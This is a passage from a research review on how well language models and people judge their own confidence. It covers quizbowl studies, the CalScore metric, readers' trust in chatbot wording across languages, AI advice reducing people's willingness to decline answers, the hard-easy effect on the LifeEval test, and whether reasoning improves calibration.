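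In every subject, GPT-4 had a worse ratio of right to wrong interruptions than people, while GPT-4o had a slightly better one. The strongest human teams did far better than the rest. The evidence suggests only that skilled players judged their guesses better than some older models did, on questions written to mislead a related model.

### Why CalScore punishes honest doubt

Sung and colleagues also propose CalScore, a measure that takes account of how early people could answer but is not a calibration score in the usual sense. At each clue, the model has a confidence c in its guess, and g is 1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. If we leave out the human part for now, CalScore averages g × c over a question's clues, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from 1, so lower is better.

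If a guess has a chance p of being right, its average contribution is

p × c − (1 − p) × c = (2p − 1)c

When p is above 0.5, this grows with c, so the model does best by claiming 100%. When p is below 0.5, it does best by claiming 0%. The table shows a ten-clue question on which the model gives the same confidence each time.

| Right guesses | Confidence | CalScore without the human part | Brier score |
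|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.435 | 0.24 |
| 6 of 10 | 100% | 0.392 | 0.40 |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 0.543 | 0.24 |
| 4 of 10 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.40 |

In both cases, exaggerating confidence improves CalScore but worsens the Brier score. The two scores can also rank models differently on real data. Based on stated confidence, GPT-4o had a better ECE and Brier score than GPT-4 but a worse CalScore.

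The full version multiplies each clue's contribution by 1 − h, where h rises as more human teams answer correctly. This factor doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so all-or-nothing claims remain the best strategy, but it makes early clues count for more. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a wrong guess at an early clue and in a right guess at a late one. The two cancel, giving a score of 0.50. If half of the human answers are right by the late clue, the weighted score rises to 0.61.

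Sung and colleagues found that all six models they scored did worse with the weighting, and they interpret this as a sign that models fall short of people. But the weighting gives less credit for late clues, when models are most often right, so the models would probably have scored somewhat worse however well they judged themselves. CalScore may be a reasonable way to reward early, correct answers, but it can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

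### Playing alongside a computer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tournament that put people and AI systems on the same teams. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose among 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When people interrupted, they were wrong 20.0% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the AI systems.

Teams could stop an AI teammate from interrupting. One team did so after its AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. This is better evidence than the error rate alone that the AI systems interrupted too readily, because it partly accounts for what an interruption was worth to the team. However, 73% of the teams' decisions to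 silence an AI came later than ideal.

In bonus rounds, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers. Picking an AI teammate at random would have scored 59.4%, and always knowing which of the two to believe would have scored 77.6%, so the teams did very well at deciding when to trust an answer.

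They did so with little help from the confidence scores. When people and an AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was little better than chance. This may be partly because the systems had different builders, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

People were also biased. When their first answer was wrong and one AI teammate agreed with it, they failed to switch to the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

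### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

Most chatbot users see no confidence score, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty readers can detect this way. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in free text. The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence, which was the probability of the chosen letter for the exam questions and P(True) for the trivia questions.

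A second experiment, with 179 people, used explanations of three lengths and three levels of stated confidence: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". The "matched" columns in the table show how readers did when the wording fitted the model's internal confidence.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, readers, matched | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers | AUROC, readers, matched |
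|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. Readers also believed the exam answers too readily. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers than people who didn't.

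Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. But PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full exam, yet its readers had the largest calibration error.

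Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words. Its shortest had a median of 9 and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across all three models, the average reader's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

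Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps, but only in a simulation. Every question had appeared with each explanation style for some readers, and Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the style matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65% and "I am sure" when it was above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to get the best scores on the same data, which inflates the result. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs instead, the GPT-3.5 readers had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, still clearly better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording was consistently reliable, so the simulation is not evidence of how people would learn to read one.

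Better judgements of the exam answers did not lead to better choices, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a better one. Participants could replace the model's answer with their own, but they kept it 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

This study measures how much of the information in the models' token probabilities is lost in their prose. The models' confidence came from those probabilities, which readers never saw, so the gap doesn't mean that people have worse intuitions than models.

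### Confident wording in other languages

The same words can also signal different amounts of doubt in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to include an expression of confidence when answering exam questions. The models' wording broadly matched how speakers of each language usually express confidence. For example, GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and used strong expressions in 80% of its Mandarin ones. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate than its others, but the Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly with the strength of the wording.

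The researchers then gave hard geography questions to three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers left Mandarin out of this test because the models had produced too few weak expressions in it.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
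|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues treat the last row as the risk of relying on a confident wrong answer. More hedging did not protect Japanese speakers, because the same people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. A warning that works in one language may therefore be too weak in another.

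The risk figures are rough because they combine people's choices about geography with GPT-4o's errors on exams, and assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Participants who saw no answer could not do otherwise, but real users can also judge whether an answer sounds plausible. Strongly worded answers are right about 85% of the time, so whether relying on them is a mistake depends on how much harm an error would do and how easy the answer is to check.

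### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who doubt their answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether they still do this when a chatbot is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. The later experiments used recordings of its answers so that everyone who asked for advice got a reply.

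In the rows marked "with money", participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
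| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People answered more questions with the advice than without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

Study 2 also measured confidence, and people were far more overconfident with AI. Without AI or money, their average confidence was 30% and they got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their average confidence was 76% and they got 10% right, so they were overconfident by 66 points.

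Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. But people were still not nearly careful enough. Under the payment rule in Study 3, those with access to AI lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

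The researchers chose at random who could use the AI, so the experiments are good evidence that the advice caused these changes. They are weaker evidence that people behaved unreasonably. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what you can know beforehand. Participants never saw the model's name, and chatbots answer many questions well. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

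The experiments also don't show why people stopped declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the level of confidence at which people feel they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that the advice raised their confidence without changing that level. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with access to AI estimated theirs at 74% on average in Study 2. Their confidence was mistaken, but answering was the right decision given that confidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people decline with and without AI.

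Six questions about films are also a narrow test, however many people answer them. And the advice was not entirely wrong, since one of the 18 recorded answers said that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, which is correct according to the researchers' own answer key.

The biggest limitation is that advice this bad cannot show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Measuring that requires both kinds, as in the quizbowl bonus rounds, where teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But those players were experts, and they had to settle on their own answer before they saw the AI's.

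## Do models misjudge themselves in the same ways as people?

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, largely because they make random errors in judging difficulty. If models do the same, they may have learned the pattern from human writing in their training text, or it may be an error that any fallible judge would make.

Michael and colleagues looked for this pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They tested the models on true-or-false trivia, science trivia, reading questions from a college entrance exam, logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, and a new test called LifeEval. In a sixth set, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were false. No people took these tests, so the comparison with people relies on older research.

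### Easy tests and hard tests

The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but the gap varied greatly between tests. The table shows averages across the 11 models, with overconfidence in percentage points.

| Test | Right | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | 10 |
| Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | 25 |
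| LifeEval | 53% | 61% | 7 |
| Rating supplied answers | 52% | 69% | 17 |

Models would have appeared underconfident on a benchmark with only the first two tests. Weighting all six tests equally gives an average confidence of 80% and an average accuracy of 73%, so the overall figures also depend on how much each test counts.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models, so it doesn't describe any of them. Four models got about 96% right with 94% confidence, while the other seven got 37% right with 78% confidence. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the groups, but confidence differed by only 16. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for six models on questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models were overconfident, and the stronger ones were well calibrated or underconfident. This pattern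 will appear in any group whose accuracy varies more than its confidence.

### Guessing when someone will die

The tests in the table differ in much more than difficulty. LifeEval uses the same kind of question throughout and varies only the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

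The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* shows how many of 100,000 newborn Americans would still be alive at each age, so the true probability is easy to compute. Suppose a man has reached 25 and the model guesses that he will die at 78. The guess is within five years if he dies at any age from 73 to 83:

probability = (alive at 73 − alive at 84) ÷ alive at 25 = (64,379 − 35,557) ÷ 97,963 ≈ 29%

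A model that stated 35% confidence in a guess with about a 29% chance of being within five years of a man's age at death would be overconfident by about 6 points. The same guess has an 8% chance of being within one year, 55% within ten and 86% within twenty. Deaths among these men peak in their mid-eighties, so the best guess for the five-year question is 85, which has a 35% chance of being correct. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct, which is 0.65 here. They compare confidence with a known probability instead of with one person's death, so luck has almost no effect on the scores.

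At the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. At the twenty-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The models were therefore overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, a pattern known in people as the hard-easy effect. It came mostly from the six models that Michael and colleagues call chat models, as opposed to reasoning models.

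| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row would be 0 for a model whose confidence fell as much as the true probability did, and about 1 for a model whose confidence did not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed from question to question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053.

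The prompt asked the chat models to write a short explanation too, so this comparison doesn't fully separate intuition from reasoning. The reasoning models were also generally larger, which may explain part of their advantage.

### Had the models seen the life tables?

The life tables are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the figures can calculate the answer instead of using intuition. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the explanations in all 8,261 replies for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 22% of the replies. The share was 72% for DeepSeek-R1, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for OpenAI's o3, but under 1% for the two Claude reasoning models. One of those was Claude Sonnet 4, so it was judging some of its own replies.

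Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect both remained in the replies that showed no sign of using the tables, but the three most exposed models had only 35 to 45 such replies each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it had 692. Its ECE on them was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3 on similar numbers of replies. So at least one reasoning model did well without obviously using the tables, although a model could use them without mentioning them.

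### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared models with the people who took Moore and Healy's easy and hard quizzes in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave the models ten science questions at a time, from high-school to expert level, and found that the models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did. In one extreme case, Gemma 2, a small Google model, estimated that it would get 99% of high-school biology questions and 97% of expert chemistry questions right, but it got 88% and 29%. Moore and Healy's participants estimated their scores at 86% after easy quizzes and 15% after hard ones, and they scored 7% on the hard ones.

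The models and the people answered different questions, because Xu and colleagues could not obtain the originals. The format must have differed too, since the models chose among four options, where guessing alone earns 25%, and people averaged only 7% on their hard quizzes. People who have to write down an answer can hardly fail to notice when they don't have one, but a multiple-choice question can hide this by always offering a plausible option.

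The models were also older chat models, which the LifeEval results suggest are the least sensitive kind. On the scale in the last row of the LifeEval table, Moore and Healy's participants would score about 0.12, close to the reasoning models' 0.17 and far from the chat models' 0.73. This comparison is only rough because the tasks are so different.

Other models have the same weakness. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings were poor predictors of whether they would succeed.

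### Confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues also asked for the estimate and the answers separately. One prompt told the model to read ten questions and estimate how many it could answer correctly. Another asked only for the letters of the answers. Neither allowed any explanation, so the method fits the definition of intuition well. The table shows average ECE, in percentage points, for this method and for a single prompt that asked for the answers and the estimate together. These averages were recalculated from the individual results because the paper seems to have swapped its overall averages for Claude and GPT-4o.

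| Model | Biology, together | Biology, separate | Expert science, together | Expert science, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 7 | 14 | 39 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9 | 14 | 50 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 28 | 16 |

The models answered about 90% of the high-school and college biology questions correctly, but only between a quarter and two-thirds of each set of expert questions. Separate estimates were generally lower. This improved calibration on the expert questions, where the models had been far too confident, but worsened it for Llama and Claude on biology. Only GPT-4o's estimates also became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

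The effect could be large. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o estimated that it would get 78% right when it answered them at the same time, and 25% when it only estimated. It got 36% right in both cases, so it went from 42 points overconfident to 11 points underconfident. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but they say the mechanism is unclear.

### Trusting an answer because it is your own

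A model may also become more confident when it sees its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. A chatbot's software labels each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. The researchers gave the same answer one label or the other and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They did this with all four options for each question in the 57-subject exam that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced.

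Six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal rating such as "low" or "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. This pattern is the opposite of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to. That would often be sensible, since these models choose the right option much more than 25% of the time. But the researchers had planted the answers, and three-quarters were wrong, so the cue was misleading. Their multiple-choice results may therefore exaggerate how much this bias harms calibration in ordinary use. The bias also appeared with the models' own answers to school mathematics problems, though, where it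 raised confidence by 10 to 20 points and ECE by 0.08 to 0.14.

A model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

This bias may also have affected the study by Michael and colleagues. When their models rated supplied answers, the prompt presented those answers as the models' own earlier ones. Some of the 17 points of overconfidence on that test could come from this wording.

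People also tend to stand by their choices, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar tendency in Google's Gemma 3. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and could then change its answer. It did so 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". Researchers can't run the same experiment on people, because people remember what they chose.

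The models could also be too easy to sway. In most trials, they received advice from another, fictitious model with a stated accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its choice and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice too much weight by this standard, and much more than they gave to supporting advice. A model can therefore tend to stick with an answer it treats as its own and still change it too readily when someone objects.

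### Playing an expert or a layman

A model's confidence also depends on the role it plays. Xu and colleagues asked models to estimate how many questions an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person could answer, and then to answer the questions in that role. The estimates were higher for experts and lower for laymen, but accuracy hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues asked models how well "A", described as an expert or a layman, would do, and conclude from the estimates that roles bias models' confidence. But it is reasonable to expect an expert to do better. The models' mistake was in how they played the role, since a model playing a layman still answered as well as before. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also expected a randomly chosen person to do worse than themselves, whereas people expect others to beat them on hard quizzes. The models were probably right, because few people can answer expert science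 questions.

The tests of race, gender and age are more convincing, because the prompt assigned the role with "You are" and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every role, and more so as women than as men, while GPT-4o changed little. The race findings are hard to interpret, because the paper's introduction describes models as more confident in Asian roles than in others, but its conclusion describes them as underconfident in Asian roles.

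### Are models unsure about the same questions as people?

A model could be as overconfident as people on average but be uncertain about completely different answers. Kyle Moore and colleagues compared the uncertainty of 30 open models with that of people, question by question. They measured people's uncertainty by how widely their answers were spread over the options and how long they took to respond.

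Older adults answered 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and models tended to be less certain on the ones that divided people. The correlations were weak to moderate, and larger models did not resemble people more. The resemblance almost disappeared when models answered the same questions in their own words. It was also very weak on questions of opinion, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach.

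The models' internal states held more information about human uncertainty than their answers did. For the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the best correlation with human uncertainty was 0.32 using the model's token probabilities and about 0.6 using a predictor trained on its internal states. The model may simply represent how obscure a topic is, which would help to predict where people disagree, so this result doesn't mean that the model itself was unsure.

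The team also concludes that models tend to be better calibrated than people, based on average errors of 0.21 to 0.23 for people on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers inferred people's confidence from response times or from the spread of answers (as 1 minus the normalized entropy), rather than asking for it. Suppose 70% of people choose the right option and 10% choose each of the other three. Their inferred confidence is only 32%, so the calibration error is 0.38, even if everyone would have reported 70% confidence. The human figures are therefore weak evidence of how people's confidence compares with models'.

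In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), between 25 and 30 people directly rated how likely each of 210 conclusions was, given partial information. Their ratings were graded and varied, and none of the eight reasoning models tested reproduced the distributions. But some of the variation must come from differences between people, which repeated runs of one model cannot be expected to match.

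### Imitation or noise?

Sun and colleagues argue that models are prone to learn overconfidence because they train on what people write. The clearest sign that models imitate people is their preference for round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, as people's often are, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues examined were such round numbers. But models could copy the way people write percentages without copying their overconfidence.

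Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise, which can be roughly checked against their figures. For a judge like respondent C, if the correlation between confidence and the true probability is r, overconfidence should rise by 1 − r² for each unit of difficulty. The predicted rise is 0.12 for the reasoning models, whose correlation was 0.94, and 0.77 for the chat models, whose correlation was 0.48. The observed rises were 0.17 and 0.73, so a judge with the same correlations would show about the same effect without imitating anyone.

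"Noise" describes this problem poorly, because every LifeEval question includes its margin of error and Claude Haiku 3 barely used it. Noise of this kind also leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy, but the chat models were overconfident by 14 points on average, so something else must have raised their confidence.

Imitation could be part of the cause of models' overconfidence, but post-training is a better candidate. Moore and colleagues found that post-training made models' uncertainty less like people's and, on multiple-choice questions, less well calibrated. If models were overconfident mainly because they resembled people, the base models should have been worse calibrated, since they were more human-like. The case for post-training is weaker when models write their confidence as a percentage, because even base models do this badly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that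 these percentages had an average ECE of 0.39 in base models and 0.61 in post-trained chatbots, counting all four answer options. Human text may account for some of the base models' error, but not for the increase after post-training.

Newer models don't always show the hard-easy effect. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, including those whose answers hardly anyone could know. On these, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options, but were right more often. The human volunteer was also slightly underconfident on them. Hard questions need not cause overconfidence if they are recognizably hard. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books.

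Don Moore, who worked on both LifeEval and the human quizzes, has run studies that gave people and models the same task. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes one based on the television game *Family Feud*, in which players guess how others answered a survey. People and models then estimated their own and others' scores, so that the study could measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes another study, which asks for a probability for each possible value and tests whether the resulting distributions are narrower than the true one. Moore had not published results from either study by early December 2026. The platform collected researchers' predictions of the results until 30 November for the *Family Feud* study and until June for the other.

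## Do deliberation and feedback improve confidence?

People can improve on an intuition by thinking again, looking for reasons they may be wrong, or learning how their earlier answers turned out. Models can do something similar by writing out their reasoning or using a user's feedback on their earlier answers. If these steps help one more than the other, whichever is better calibrated at first may not be afterward.

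### First answers and second thoughts

In her talk *INSTINCT VS REASON*, the psychologist Valerie Thompson divides an intuition into an answer and a judgement of how right that answer feels. She calls this judgement the feeling of rightness and proposes that it makes the answer compelling.

Psychologists study the feeling of rightness by asking people for a quick answer and a rating of how right it feels, then letting them reconsider for as long as they like. In one experiment, 104 people did a version of a well-known card puzzle. In the puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you can see A, D, 3 and 7. You have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choices are A and 7, because an A with a 7 on its back would break the rule. Many people mistakenly choose A and 3, the two cards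 that the rule mentions. In the experiment, answers that followed this habit of choosing the mentioned cards came faster, felt more right and received less reconsideration.

The feeling of rightness still carries some information. Another 103 people solved four kinds of problems, some with a tempting answer that conflicted with logic or probability. First answers felt less right on those problems, and the difference was larger among people with greater cognitive ability. But a rating of rightness is not a probability, so we learn more from these experiments about when people think again than about whether thinking again improves their calibration.

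### Reasons against, and practice with feedback

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did measure calibration. In their 1980 experiments, people's confidence matched their accuracy much better when they listed reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. The psychologists then had people choose first and write down a reason supporting their choice, a reason against it, or both. Only writing reasons against the choice helped, presumably because people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

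In the same year, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published a training study in which participants went through 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A shorter course of three sessions had similar results.

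A quick gain with limited transfer is what we would expect if people mainly learn to adjust the confidence levels they state. Respondent A, who is right on 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence, can start saying 80% after seeing that figure once. This correction would be wrong in a subject where A's 90% answers are right 90% of the time, and it would not help A spot which answers are mistaken. However, some later research reports that the benefits of training extend to estimates in people's own field of work.

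### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Early evidence on deliberation in models is about accuracy, not confidence. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 short mathematical puzzles to people and to ten OpenAI models. In one kind of puzzle, something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days, and the solver must say when the space was half full. The right answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

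The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. Larger models could interpret the puzzles well enough to give the tempting wrong answers, and a late version of GPT-3 did so more often than people. ChatGPT, which came later, gave those answers less often than that version of GPT-3.

| Judge | Written reasoning | Right | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not controlled | 38% | 55% |
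| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | None | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | Told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | In 97% of replies | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | In about 85% of replies | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | Forbidden | 88% | 10% |

Reasoning helped GPT-3 avoid the tempting wrong answer, but it often gave a different wrong answer instead. ChatGPT-4, however, was right far more often than people even when it could give only the shortest possible answer, and forbidding reasoning did not significantly change ChatGPT-3.5's performance. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these models had well-developed intuitions.

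Such an intuition can be narrow. GPT-3's accuracy on doubling puzzles rose from 12% to 92% after it saw seven solved examples, but it only had to learn to subtract one from the total. The researchers wrote new puzzles so that models could not have memorized them, but ChatGPT had probably seen many of the same form.

They also tried questions with a false premise, such as how many animals of each kind Moses (rather than Noah) took on the Ark. GPT-3 accepted the false premise in 72% of these questions, and in 28% when prompted to check for invalid assumptions. Looking for a specific kind of error helped, as it does when people list reasons against their answer. However, they did not ask the model for its confidence, so a model that switched from 30 days to 59 might have been equally sure of both answers.

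### Varying the reasoning in one model

Comparing different models is a poor way to learn how reasoning affects confidence. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval, but the two groups also differed in size and training. A cleaner experiment varies only how much a single model reasons.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of factual questions. They let it reason normally, prevented it from reasoning, or cut its reasoning down to only the steps that supported its final answer. The harder set was NonambigQA, in which each question has a single clear answer.

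| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy, trivia | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, harder set | AUROC, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.150 | 0.69 | 0.359 | 0.62 |
| Supporting steps only | 73% | 0.161 | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| Full | 73% | 0.042 | 0.78 | 0.195 | 0.75 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the better calibration did not come from knowing more answers. Reasoning that contained only support for the answer improved discrimination but left ECE about as high as no reasoning did. ECE fell substantially only when the reasoning included false starts and rejected alternatives. This closely resembles what Koriat and colleagues found in people, but the cause may differ, because deleting the alternatives also removed the model's evidence that it had hesitated.

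A passage in which the model explicitly assessed its own confidence made little difference to its calibration. Yoon and colleagues also asked several models for their confidence at eleven points from the start to the end of their reasoning. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated, while ordinary chat models did not, and some got worse. Chat models improved when the prompt contained three examples of a reasoning model's detours. Forcing a reasoning model to continue by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably help, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model considers rather than how long it reasons.

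Several studies of newer models point the same way, with smaller effects:

- *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that GPT-5 was better calibrated, both in numbers and in words, when it used about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question than when it used none.
- In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of the gain may reflect better answers.
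- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked for 90% ranges for quantities that would become known later. From low to high effort, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's ranges that contained the truth rose from 65% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, and GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78%.

Wider ranges alone would have raised these shares, but Opus also improved on a score that penalizes width. Every model was still well below 90%.

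### When more reasoning doesn't help

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found that more reasoning effort made models' 95% ranges wider but, across all the reasoning models, had no significant effect on how often the ranges contained the truth. They asked for ranges for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

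The comparison is biased against high effort, because models left more questions unanswered at low effort and the ones they did answer tended to be easier. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89% unanswered at low effort because it ran out of tokens before it could reply. This bias can't explain why, at every setting, ranges that should have missed the correct answer 5% of the time missed it more than half the time.

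Reasoning can also make confidence less well calibrated, as *Beyond Calibration* found for one of its two models on logic puzzles. The table gives ECE before and after the models reasoned and answered.

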